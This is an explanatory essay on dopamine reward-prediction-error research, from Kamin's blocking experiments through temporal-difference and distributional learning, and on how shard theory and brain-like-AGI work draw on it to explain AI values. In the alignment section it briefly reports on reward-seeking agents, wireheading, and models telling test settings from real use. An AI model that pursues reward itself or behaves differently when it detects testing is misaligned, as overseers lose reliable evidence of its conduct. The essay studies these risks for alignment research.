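# Brain reward learning models as a basis for theories of how AI systems acquire values

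## Rewards, learned values and the argument from brains to AI

Brain reward learning models describe how animals, including people, learn from outcomes that are better or worse than they expected. In the best-known model, nerve cells that release the chemical dopamine signal a *reward prediction error*, which is the reward just received plus the new prediction of future reward, minus the old prediction. The mathematics came from computer science, where engineers use it to train machines. This overlap has encouraged some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to behave as people want, to draw on the brain to explain how AI systems acquire values. They suggest that if reward shapes what people come to care about, training may shape what an AI system comes to care about in much the same way. The best-known theories of this kind are shard theory, which Quintin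 Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, and Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI, a possible future artificial general intelligence that learns on principles similar to the brain's.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, its environment responds, and the agent occasionally receives a reward, which is a number that counts as good or bad. Unlike in supervised learning, where each example comes with its answer, the agent isn't shown the correct action. It has to discover better actions by trying things, including some it has no reason to favour yet.

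Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the example of a person, the agent, who goes for pizza with friends after work. The agent takes a bite, and the taste triggers a reward signal in the brain. The earlier steps, such as walking there, queuing and taking out a wallet, produce no reward. The agent gets through them by following a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. After ordering at the till, the agent takes out the wallet. When a slice is near the agent's mouth and there is nothing left to chew, the agent bites.

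Most reinforcement learning systems also keep a *value function*, a learned estimate of the reward to expect from a situation onward. For a situation s it is

V(s) = E(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after, E an average over the ways things might go, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Say the bite is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. At the shop door, with the bite three steps off, the value is 0.81. At the till it is 0.9, and with the slice in hand it is 1. The door feeds nobody, but it has a high value because of what usually comes next. A learner does not start out with these numbers. It has to estimate them from its own experience.

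The learning algorithm must also solve *credit assignment*, which means determining which of the evening's many thoughts and actions should become more likely after the rewarding bite. Turner's candidates include the thought that it would be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the shop is nearby, and the movement that got the wallet out. An algorithm that strengthened only the action just before the reward would teach the eater only to bite. Agüera y Arcas explains in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that temporal-difference learning avoids this by using each prediction to correct the one before it, so a good move can receive credit long before the food arrives or the game ends. In many such systems, a "critic" holds the value function and an "actor" holds the policy. The critic's predictions are checked against the rewards from the actor's moves, and the actor shifts towards moves that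 the critic rates highly. Both can begin with random guesses, provided the problem is not too hard and random moves sometimes lead to a reward. Other algorithms have no critic and adjust the policy directly.

### Reward, predicted reward and learned value

In everyday talk about reward, people conflate three things: the reward itself, which is the signal that the taste of pizza sets off; the predicted reward, which is the 0.81 at the shop door; and what the eater has come to want, which may be pizza, the company of friends, or an evening away from the office. The word "value" adds to the confusion because it means predicted reward in reinforcement learning and something a person cares about in ethics. A *learned value* is a value in the ethical sense, something an agent has come to want or care about.

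Reward, predicted reward and learned value are distinct. The eater can get reward without predicting it, as when the first bite is unexpectedly good, or predict reward and not get it, as when the shop turns out to be closed. To separate reward from learned value, Turner considers a choice between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers the first option. If the eater was thinking about friends and food on the way to the shop, credit assignment strengthens those thoughts, and the eater becomes someone who seeks out friends and food. If the eater was instead thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment strengthens that thought, and the eater becomes slightly more inclined to seek reward for its own sake. The same bite and the same reward signal can therefore produce different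 learned values, depending on what was happening in the learner at the time.

Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But he doubts that pleasure and reward prediction error are the same thing in the brain, so this preference would not make people reward optimizers in his sense.

Philosophers face a version of the same difficulty, which Paul de Font-Reaulx calls the puzzle of reward in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). Theorists want reward to be both a teaching signal simple enough to be inborn and what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. If reward is the inborn signal that food, sex and injury trigger, then love and science are roundabout ways of triggering it, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it directly, a prospect known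 as wireheading. If reward is instead the achievement of sophisticated goals, such as a mathematical proof or the happiness of one's children, theorists have to explain where those goals came from. Learning is one possible answer, but it seems to need a target before the goals exist. De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate the two roles. On this view, reward signals are evidence about what is worth pursuing, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. The agent is no more pursuing the signals than people are seeing their retinas. One can accept that the signal and the goal are separate while doubting that the signal is evidence.

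### The parts of the brain involved

The dopamine neurons involved in reward learning sit in the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. They send fibres to much of the brain, most densely to the striatum. The striatum, deep beneath the cortex, plays a large part in choosing actions and learning how good they are. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, does most of the planning and modelling of the world. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contain many of the inborn circuits behind hunger, thirst, fleeing and mating.

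In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone follows Byrnes in dividing the brain into two parts. The first includes the cortex and striatum, produces little of use at birth and learns throughout life. The second, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the signals that train the first. Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, puts more than 90 per cent of the brain in the learning part. The anatomy is textbook material, but this way of dividing it is a hypothesis.

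### Alignment, and why the origin of values matters to it

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe alignment as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways humans prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the system should do this without undesirable behaviour such as deception or manipulation. Both descriptions concern behaviour, so a practical reader may wonder why a system's values matter, and especially why their origins do.

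The trouble is that developers can only observe behaviour in the situations they try. Take a cleaning robot, a variation on another of Turner's examples. Its trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, and all the training happens in a room with blue walls. One robot might come out of this caring about tidy floors, another about being in blue rooms, a third about getting the button pressed. During training they may all earn full marks. Put them in a green room with the button within reach, and they part ways. Turner's general point is that selecting an agent for reward selects it equally for anything that always goes along with reward, so the training score cannot show which of these the agent has latched on to. (To credit a robot with a learned value in this sense is to say that it steers towards some outcome across many situations. It need not feel anything.)

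Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in the constitution it published for them in January 2026 that training may have accidentally given current models flawed values. It names faulty specifications and faulty training methods as possible causes, and says the models may be unaware of the flaw. Testing is only a limited remedy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. A theory that could predict learned values from the training process would therefore be useful where tests fail. Researchers look to brains for such a theory because the human brain is the one familiar system in which a learning process has produced something that people recognise as values.

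### How developers train language models

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are trained in two broad phases. In the first, pre-training, the model receives text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). When the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the strengths of the connections in its artificial neural network. Aalto University's course notes *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* put the amount of text for large models at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The right answer at each position is the token that actually followed in the text, so pre-training involves no reward in the sense of the pizza example.

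Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into something people can use. Developers usually continue with curated examples of good answers, and then reinforcement learning begins. It comes in two main varieties:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers. Since people are slow and expensive, developers commonly train a second model to predict the judgements and use its score as the reward. A variant called constitutional AI, which *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) describes, hands much of the judging to another language model that works from a written list of values.
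- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running a piece of code against tests.

The terms from the pizza shop example partly apply to language models. The policy is the network, which maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token. The reward is the score. Credit assignment can be very coarse, with a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long. In the usual set-up, the score never appears in the text that the model reads, and it affects the model only by changing the weights.

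Other parts of the analogy fit poorly. A language model has no hypothalamus and does not get hungry, and somebody at a company chose its rewards. It has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and why, before it receives its first reward. Turner noted in his 2022 essay that starting from a pre-trained language model would make a difference he had not yet tried to analyse.

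### The argument in three links

Theories that reason from the brain to the values of AI systems rely on a chain of three claims.

1. (Learning) The brain learns in a certain way. Inborn circuits supply rewards, prediction errors drive the learning, and credit assignment strengthens what led to the reward.
2. (Values) That way of learning produces human values.
3. (Transfer) The training of AI systems is similar enough to the brain's way of learning for the same account to explain how they acquire values.

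Shard theory shows the step from Learning to Values most directly. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives an example in which a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. This creates an influence on later decisions that becomes active when the friend is near. Pope and Turner call such influences shards and hold that human values consist of them. Byrnes relies on the same three links but applies Transfer to different systems. He expects future developers to converge on brain-like designs, and he applies his account of the brain to those systems.

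Each link in the argument can fail while the others hold. The link about learning would fail if dopamine signaled something other than reward prediction error, or if that signal were a minor part of how brains learn. Even Agüera y Arcas, who writes admiringly of the temporal-difference account, warns that it describes what the brain does neither completely nor exactly.

A theory of reward learning could be right about dopamine in every detail and still be a poor theory of human values, if much of what people care about comes from inference, from culture, or more directly from the genes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. The person's desire changes through inference, which doesn't require a new reward signal.

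Even if reward learning perfectly explains human values, it might not explain how AI systems acquire theirs. Marblestone, a supporter of Byrnes's programme, makes this point in his Asterisk essay. Developers do not train language models the way Byrnes thinks the brain trains itself. If large enough language models can reach general intelligence without that kind of training, Byrnes's model is of little use for AI safety.

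The argument needs all three claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If a reader gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If any claim is false, the conclusion loses its support from neuroscience but could still be true. Turner's case that trained agents need not seek reward rests in good part on how learning algorithms update a neural network, and that part would stand even if every theory of dopamine were wrong.

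How much similarity Transfer requires depends on the conclusion. To argue that an AI system may end up wanting something other than its reward, it may be enough that training, like reward in the brain, strengthens whatever produced the good result. The claim that an AI system could acquire compassion the way a child does requires far more similarity, because the system would also need something in place of the child's inborn social rewards, and perhaps something like a childhood in which to learn from them.

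## From animal learning to dopamine neurons, 1968 to 2013

The evidence for the first link, the claim about how brains learn, begins with experiments that gave rats electric shocks. Psychologists had known since Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs that an animal learns to respond to a neutral signal, such as a ticking metronome, if food or pain regularly follows it. The usual explanation was that the two events occurred close together in time. In the 1960s Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada, found a situation in which a signal and a shock repeatedly occurred together but the animal did not learn to respond to the signal.

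### Blocking

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, taught hungry rats to press a bar for food. While they were pressing, he switched on a noise, a light or both for three minutes and then gave a half-second shock. A rat that expects the shock presses less when the signal comes on. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal made no difference, and a ratio near 0 means the rat almost stopped pressing.

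One group of rats had eight trials with the noise and the light together. When Kamin then switched on the light alone, their median ratio was 0.05, so they had learned to fear it. Another group had sixteen trials with the noise alone before the same eight trials. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, close to the 0.44 of rats that had never seen the light before the test. The earlier training with the noise had blocked any learning about the light, and psychologists have called the effect *blocking* ever since.

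The effect was robust, and Kamin had tested more than 1,000 rats by the time of his *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* (1968). Swapping the roles of noise and light made no difference, and neither did tripling the number of joint trials to 24. With only four noise trials beforehand, blocking was only partial, and the ratio for the light was 0.26.

Kamin first guessed that the rats were so occupied with the noise that they failed to notice the light. His records ruled out the simple version of that explanation. On the first joint trial, before the shock could teach them anything new, 106 of 153 rats pressed relatively more than on their last trial with the noise alone, and only 17 pressed relatively less, so they had noticed a difference. Kamin's alternative was that the light was redundant because the noise already predicted the shock perfectly. When the light gave new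 information, because no shock followed the noise and light together, the rats needed only one such trial to start treating the pair differently from the noise.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula. In simplified form, each signal present on a trial changes its strength V by

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

where λ is the strength that the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome minus what the signals together led the animal to expect.

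Suppose the shock can support a strength of 1 and long training has brought the noise to 1. Adding a light with strength 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the error at 0, so the light stays at 0 however many joint trials follow. If noise and light both start at 0, they share the error and both gain strength. If a few noise trials have brought the noise only to 0.6, the light can gain strength from the remaining error of 0.4, so the block is partial. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) stresses that this explanation depends on calculating the error from the summed strengths. If each signal had its own error, the light would gain strength just as fast with a well-trained noise beside it as without one.

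Some of the rule's gaps were obvious from the start. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that it does not represent time and treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot explain how an animal learns *when* to expect the food. It also has trouble explaining second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal that has only ever come before another signal.

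### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto filled these gaps in the 1980s. Sutton wanted to make a machine learning algorithm out of the existing mathematical models of conditioning, as Agüera y Arcas recounts. If a prediction concerns all the reward still to come, the learner seemingly has to wait until all of it has arrived before checking the prediction, and has to remember in the meantime which connections to adjust. Sutton and Barto's way out was to compare successive predictions. If the predictions are right, the value of the present situation equals the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the next situation. Any mismatch is an error, and the learner can compute it one step later:

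error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and V the value function. The learner then adds α times the error to V(now). Because all the signals present still contribute to one prediction, the new rule explains blocking as well as the old one did.

In a simple example, a light (the cue) is followed by a delay and then a drop of juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and both values start at 0. Nothing signals that the light is coming, so the prediction just before it stays at 0 throughout.

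| | Error when the light comes on | Error from light to delay | Error when the juice is due | Cue's value afterwards | Delay's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Trial 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After long training, juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

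On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the learner adds half of it to the value of the delay. The cue gains nothing, because the delay was still worth 0 when the learner moved into it. On the second trial the delay is worth 0.5, so moving into it produces an error of 0.5, and the cue gains half of that. Over further trials, value spreads backwards from the juice and the error moves back with it, until only the appearance of the cue light produces an error.

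If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The cue's value doesn't start to fall until the next trial, when the cue leads to a delay worth only 0.5.

### Recordings from monkeys

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Fribourg, Switzerland, recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys to study movement and Parkinson's disease, which involves a loss of dopamine. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) describes one of the experiments. A monkey reached into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple on the end of a wire. The neurons fired a burst when its fingers touched the apple, but not in response to the arm movement, an empty box or the bare wire. In another version, which the monkeys had learned first, they saw or heard the door of the box open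 before each reach. After training on this version, 77 per cent of the neurons fired when the door opened and did not respond to the touch of the apple.

In another task a small light came on, the monkey moved its hand to a lever, and half a second later it got a drop of juice. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, lay out what the neurons did:

- Before training, they fired a burst just after the juice.
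- After training, they fired when the light came on and showed no change at the juice.
- If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, they fired at the light and then fell below their background rate at the moment when the juice should have come.

In the worked example, the errors at the time of the juice in these three cases are 1, 0 and −1. A neuron cannot fire a negative number of times, so it can signal a negative error only by firing below its background rate. The dip came more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the time, so the neurons must have had access to some internal clock.

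Peter Dayan and Read Montague, then in Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, recognised the pattern. Schultz's group had noticed in 1993 that the neurons were quiet between the signal and the juice, and had taken this as a sign that they did not encode expectation. Montague and colleagues thought the silence was what an error signal would produce, because the monkey's prediction is high during the wait but does not change, and an error signal should respond only to changes. Journals rejected the 1996 paper seven times, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013).

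Two tasks, each with two lights, give better evidence for TD learning than the basic pattern does. The first light showed the monkey which lever to press, and the second was the signal to go. In one version, the second light always came exactly one second after the first, and after training the neurons did not respond to it. In the other, the wait varied at random, and the neurons kept responding to the second light. Both "go" lights came before juice, so a neuron that responded only to signs of juice would have treated them alike. TD learning accounts for the difference because a light that comes at an unpredictable moment still provides new information. The 1996 model reproduced this difference.

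The model also predicted that if the juice came earlier than usual, dopamine neurons would fire at the new time and their activity would then dip at the usual time. When Schultz's group delivered the juice half a second early, the neurons fired but the dip did not follow. It appeared only when the juice was late. An animal that has already had its juice should stop expecting it, but the simple model had no way to represent this. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021) describes a later fix in which the learner tracks the probability that the trial has already ended.

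Schultz and colleagues also proposed how the brain might produce such a signal. It would need a measure of reward, a signal of how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two together, and a way to send the result to the connections that make the predictions. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area are a plausible place for the addition because they receive input from many regions and send fibres widely. The match was incomplete even in the original data, where between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed the responses and most also responded briefly to novel objects. Those that showed the responses did so in much the same way, but later work on distributional reinforcement learning dropped the assumption of uniform responses.

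The error signal could also guide choices, by favouring actions that turn out better than expected. In the 1996 paper, Montague and colleagues had a simplified version of their model choose cards from two decks. The pay-off from each deck depended on how often the player had chosen deck A over the last 40 cards. A far-sighted player would take about 80 per cent of the cards from deck A. The model settled at 30 to 41 per cent, near the point where the two decks paid equally, and in preliminary experiments most people got stuck there too. This result matters for later arguments about AI because it shows that a system that learns from reward prediction errors does not necessarily find the behaviour that brings the most reward.

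### A causal test in rats

Up to this point the evidence was almost entirely correlational. Dopamine neurons could reflect an error that some other part of the brain computes and learns from, much as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without moving the car. Nasser and colleagues describe a blocking experiment in which monkeys learned little about a blocked cue and their dopamine neurons did not respond to it. The theory predicts this result, but the same result would appear if the neurons merely reflected what the monkeys had learned.

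Earlier experiments had shown that rats will press a bar repeatedly to stimulate the pathways of dopamine neurons through an electrode, and that drugs that block dopamine receptors slow learning. But as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) notes, the early methods could not single out particular cells, and drugs act over long periods. A natural burst lasts about 200 milliseconds. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) avoided both problems in mice by using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light. Brief flashes were enough to reinforce an action, which showed that the bursts can act as reinforcement. Many theories of dopamine would allow this, so testing the prediction error account required producing a burst where the theory says there should be none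 and seeing whether the animal learned something it otherwise would not.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, did this with Kamin's design, using sugar water in place of shocks. Rats first learned over 14 or 15 sessions that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, with the same sugar reward. Normally the sound would block learning about the lamp, which the researchers first confirmed in other rats. In the experimental group, they used a laser to stimulate dopamine neurons for one second each time a rat received sugar during those four days. One control group received the same laser light, but its dopamine neurons could not respond to it. Another received the stimulation between trials.

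The next day all the rats saw the lamp alone, with no sugar and no stimulation. While the lamp was on in the first trial, the experimental group spent more time at the port than either control group. An artificial burst at the moment of an unsurprising reward had apparently made the rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

The experiment is famous, but its statistical results are mixed. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The preliminary experiment showed the opposite pattern, with clear blocking over three trials but not on the first. Since all the stimulated rats and their controls went through the blocking procedure, the experiment does not show how much of normal learning the stimulation restored.

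Two further experiments in the same paper strengthen the case. After rats had learned that a sound meant sugar, the researchers replaced the sugar with water in one experiment and left it out in the other. TD learning predicts a negative error here, so the rats should gradually stop responding to the sound. Rats that received stimulation when the sugar was due stopped much more slowly than the controls. In the experiment without a replacement, they still went to the port sooner and stayed longer than the controls a day later, when they received no stimulation.

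Steinberg and colleagues considered other explanations. Rats that received the stimulation while drinking one of two flavours did not come to prefer that flavour, which is evidence against the stimulation having made the sugar more valuable. The rats also spent no more time at the port before the cue than other rats did, which suggests they had not just come to like the place. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the stimulation was a second reward, since rats in these experiments did poke their noses into a hole to get it. Steinberg and colleagues reply that a separate reward would need a separate prediction error, which blocking rules out. That is true of a reward with its own error, but a bonus added to the shared error would also unblock the lamp, as more food does. The flavour test counts against this reading, though it does not exclude it. The experiment shows that dopamine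 firing can drive learning as a positive error in the equation would, but it is less clear whether the laser replaced the whole error or just increased r.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a blocked animal fails to learn about the added cue, or learns about it but does not act on it because the first cue is so much stronger. If the animal does learn, it should respond to the added cue once the first cue is weakened. Nasser and colleagues report that this sometimes happens after very long extinction, while Kamin found that his rats remained blocked. Steinberg's result fits better with a failure to learn.

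The account also needs negative errors, and evidence for them came later. Nasser and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced rats' dopamine neurons while the rats got exactly as much food as two cues together had led them to expect. The cues then lost some of their power, as if the rats had got less food than expected. Researchers still dispute what animals learn from a dopamine burst. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports experiments in which cues became linked to the events that followed them without gaining value of their own.

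### Where the reward comes from

Schultz and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their model. To make the timing work, they gave each cue a separate adjustable weight for every moment after it began, but they admitted that nobody knew how a brain might keep such a record. Punishment was another gap. Puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not set off the burst that juice did, so this signal could not by itself explain Kamin's results with frightened rats. Kamin mentions that a colleague got very similar results with pigeons and food. The learner also cannot tell from a single number what kind of reward it got. The neurons responded alike to apple and juice, and an animal guided only by this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

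The largest gap is the reward, r, which the equation takes as given. The 1996 model has an input for "salient events in the world and within the organism", and in the main simulation that input is the number 1, which the researchers supplied at time step 54. The 1997 paper notes that in engineered systems the design goals determine the rewards. Animals have no designer to set theirs. The paper also says that the reward value of a thing varies with the animal's internal state and experience. Juice, for example, is worth more to a monkey when it is thirsty. Something in the monkey must therefore register the thirst and the taste and turn them into a reward, and TD learning does not describe what that is.

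TD learning can explain how money gets its value from the food it buys, and the food from its taste, much as the door of the pizza shop got its value from the pizza. But each chain has to end in something that is rewarding without any learning, and the theory is equally compatible with any set of these innate rewards. A learner that finds sugar rewarding and one that finds a friend's smile rewarding would use the same equation but learn very different value functions. Researchers could leave this question open in the animal experiments because a thirsty monkey obviously likes juice. But a theory of human values has to specify which rewards people are born with and explain how a brain that has only just begun to learn could recognise a friendly face.

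## Traffic back into AI: distributional reinforcement learning

While neuroscientists tested temporal-difference learning in rats, computer scientists kept modifying it. The rule described so far keeps one prediction for each situation, which settles at the average of the rewards that follow. A cue that always brings 5 drops of juice therefore ends up with the same value as a cue that brings 0 or 10 drops on a coin toss. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos argued that a learning system should predict how likely each possible reward is. This approach is called *distributional reinforcement learning*.

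Three years later, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), most of them from the AI company DeepMind, reported signs of the same thing in mice. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, they compared the algorithm with recordings of dopamine neurons and concluded that the brain uses something like it. People who think AI and neuroscience can teach each other about reward often cite this episode as proof.

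### How unequal learning rates produce a range of predictions

Ordinary TD learning multiplies every error by the same learning rate. The distributional version has many predictors, each with one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative errors. For each predictor, t is the learning rate for positive errors divided by the sum of the two rates.

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and a predictor currently stands at V. Half the time the reward is 10 and the error of 10 − V pushes the prediction up. The other half of the time the reward is 0 and the error of −V pushes it down. The prediction stops drifting when the two pushes balance:

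t(10 − V) = (1 − t)V, which gives V = 10t

A predictor with t = 0.5 weights gains and losses equally and settles at the average, 5. One with t = 0.2 settles at 2, where a win is 8 above the prediction and a loss is 2 below it, so the weighted errors balance (0.2 × 8 = 0.8 × 2). One with t = 0.8 settles at 8. If the cue always brings exactly 5, all three settle at 5. The spread between the predictions therefore reflects how much the reward varies, which the average alone does not.

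Statisticians call these resting points expectiles. A predictor that adjusts according to only the sign of each error, and not its size, settles instead on a quantile, such as the boundary of the top quarter of outcomes. Dabney and colleagues used expectiles because the neurons' responses grew roughly in proportion to the error. They call a predictor with a high resting point "optimistic" and one with a low resting point "pessimistic". An optimistic predictor's resting point is still within the range of real outcomes, near the better end.

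The same calculation works for other odds. Here are the resting points for three cues that bring a reward of 10 with different probabilities:

| Share t | 10% cue | 50% cue | 90% cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 8 | 9.7 |

The optimistic predictor gives the 50% cue nearly the same value as the 90% cue, while the pessimistic one gives it a value much closer to that of the 10% cue. If every dopamine neuron used the average reward as its prediction, the 50% cue would fall at the same relative position between the other two for all of them.

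### Why it helps a machine

Distributional reinforcement learning can improve the performance of deep learning systems by a factor of two or more. This is a little odd, because the agents in Dabney and colleagues' simulations still chose their actions by the average and ignored the rest of the distribution.

Dabney and colleagues suspected that the benefit came from what the network learned to represent, and tested this with a small task. The network was shown a photograph of a dog or a bird. After a dog the reward was −1 or +3 at even odds, and after a bird it was always +1. Both average +1, so an ordinary TD learner does not need to tell dogs from birds, and it did not learn to, but the distributional learner did. After 1,000 rounds the researchers changed the rules so that dogs always brought +3, and the distributional learner adjusted much faster than the ordinary one. When they also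 replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships at that point, most of its advantage disappeared.

### The recordings from mice

Dabney and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Neir Eshel, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues had published in 2015. The recordings came from neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and the experimenters had used optogenetics to confirm that these were dopamine neurons.

In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. For each of 40 neurons, the researchers worked out a *reversal point*, the amount at which the neuron's response switched from below its background rate to above it. Some neurons switched between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest, although on the standard account they should all switch at about the same amount. When a mouse got 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly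 above their background rate, signalling a positive error, and 10 fired significantly below it, signalling a negative error.

Measurement noise would also scatter the reversal points, so the researchers estimated each one twice, from separate halves of the trials. The two estimates correlated at 0.58. Neurons also differed within a single animal. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired more in response to the 5-microlitre reward and 5 fired less.

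The second task used odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water, as in the table above. Of 31 neurons in five other mice, 10 were significantly optimistic about the 50% odour and 9 were significantly pessimistic. Chance would produce about 3 significant neurons in total.

The theory also makes a more demanding prediction, that neurons with high reversal points should respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, because a predictor that settles at 8 gives more weight to gains. The recorded neurons showed this correlation, which also held within the single mouse with the most recorded neurons.

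Finally, the researchers tried to reconstruct the reward distribution from the neurons. They treated each neuron as an expectile, with its reversal point as V and its asymmetry as t, and searched for the distribution that best explained the whole set. The result had several peaks, much like the distribution of water the mice had actually received. The same procedure applied to a simulation of ordinary TD learning did not recover that shape. This is impressive for 40 neurons, but the procedure assumes that the theory is right. It also pools neurons from six mice, so it doesn't show that any one mouse's brain held the distribution or used it.

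### Other explanations

The differences in optimism between neurons don't seem to come from the mouse being keener on some days than others, although the experimenters recorded most of the neurons in separate sessions. A neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked in anticipation of water, and four neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed in optimism.

The main evidence against the rival models is the correlation between reversal point and asymmetry. Differences in reversal point alone are weaker evidence, because ordinary TD learning could appear to produce them. Dabney and colleagues were surprised to find that simulated neurons with the same reversal point can seem to differ reliably if their firing rates are capped and their responses are noisy. But the correlation was negative in their simulation and positive in the real neurons.

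The result hardest to reconcile with that of Dabney and colleagues came from the same recordings. In 2016 Eshel, Uchida and colleagues had concluded that dopamine neurons share a response curve, scaled differently in each neuron. This shared curve explains 80 per cent of the variance over the first 600 milliseconds after the reward. Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds, because every neuron begins with a burst whatever the size of the reward, and in the remaining window the figure falls to 40 per cent. Leaving out the burst is defensible, since no neuron would have a reversal point otherwise, but how diverse the neurons look depends a good deal on when the window starts.

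Some of the diversity may also come from where the neurons send their fibres. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* reports that dopamine signals are biased up or down depending on the region of the striatum. The signals in one region resemble those of the pessimistic neurons, but the paper leaves open whether this is related to distributional learning. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* presents a model in which neurons that project to some regions consistently underestimate rewards. If each region receives only its own biased selection of signals, the full range that Dabney and colleagues decoded may not be available to any region.

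The 2020 paper also doesn't explain why neurons weight gains and losses differently. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that the asymmetry follows from the way neurons scale rewards. Other studies have looked for the distributional code outside the dopamine neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found similar differences in the anterior cingulate cortex, where neurons that were optimistic with one set of cues tended to be optimistic with another. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, recorded from the striatum of mice because little was known about whether neurons there encode more than the average reward.

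All of the 2020 evidence is correlational, as the evidence for TD learning was before Steinberg's experiment. Dabney and colleagues proposed a causal test in which stimulating only the optimistic neurons should shift the distribution an animal learns, and the shift should show in its choices. They also predicted that Kamin's blocking effect should depend on how variable the reward is, because some predictors keep producing errors even when the average reward is perfectly predicted.

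### Adding time

A single value also doesn't separate a reward's size from its delay. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, one drop of juice after one second is worth 0.5, and so are four drops after three seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth 0.9 and the second about 2.9. A learner that keeps both sets of values can distinguish the two cases, and with enough discount factors it can work out when the juice is due.

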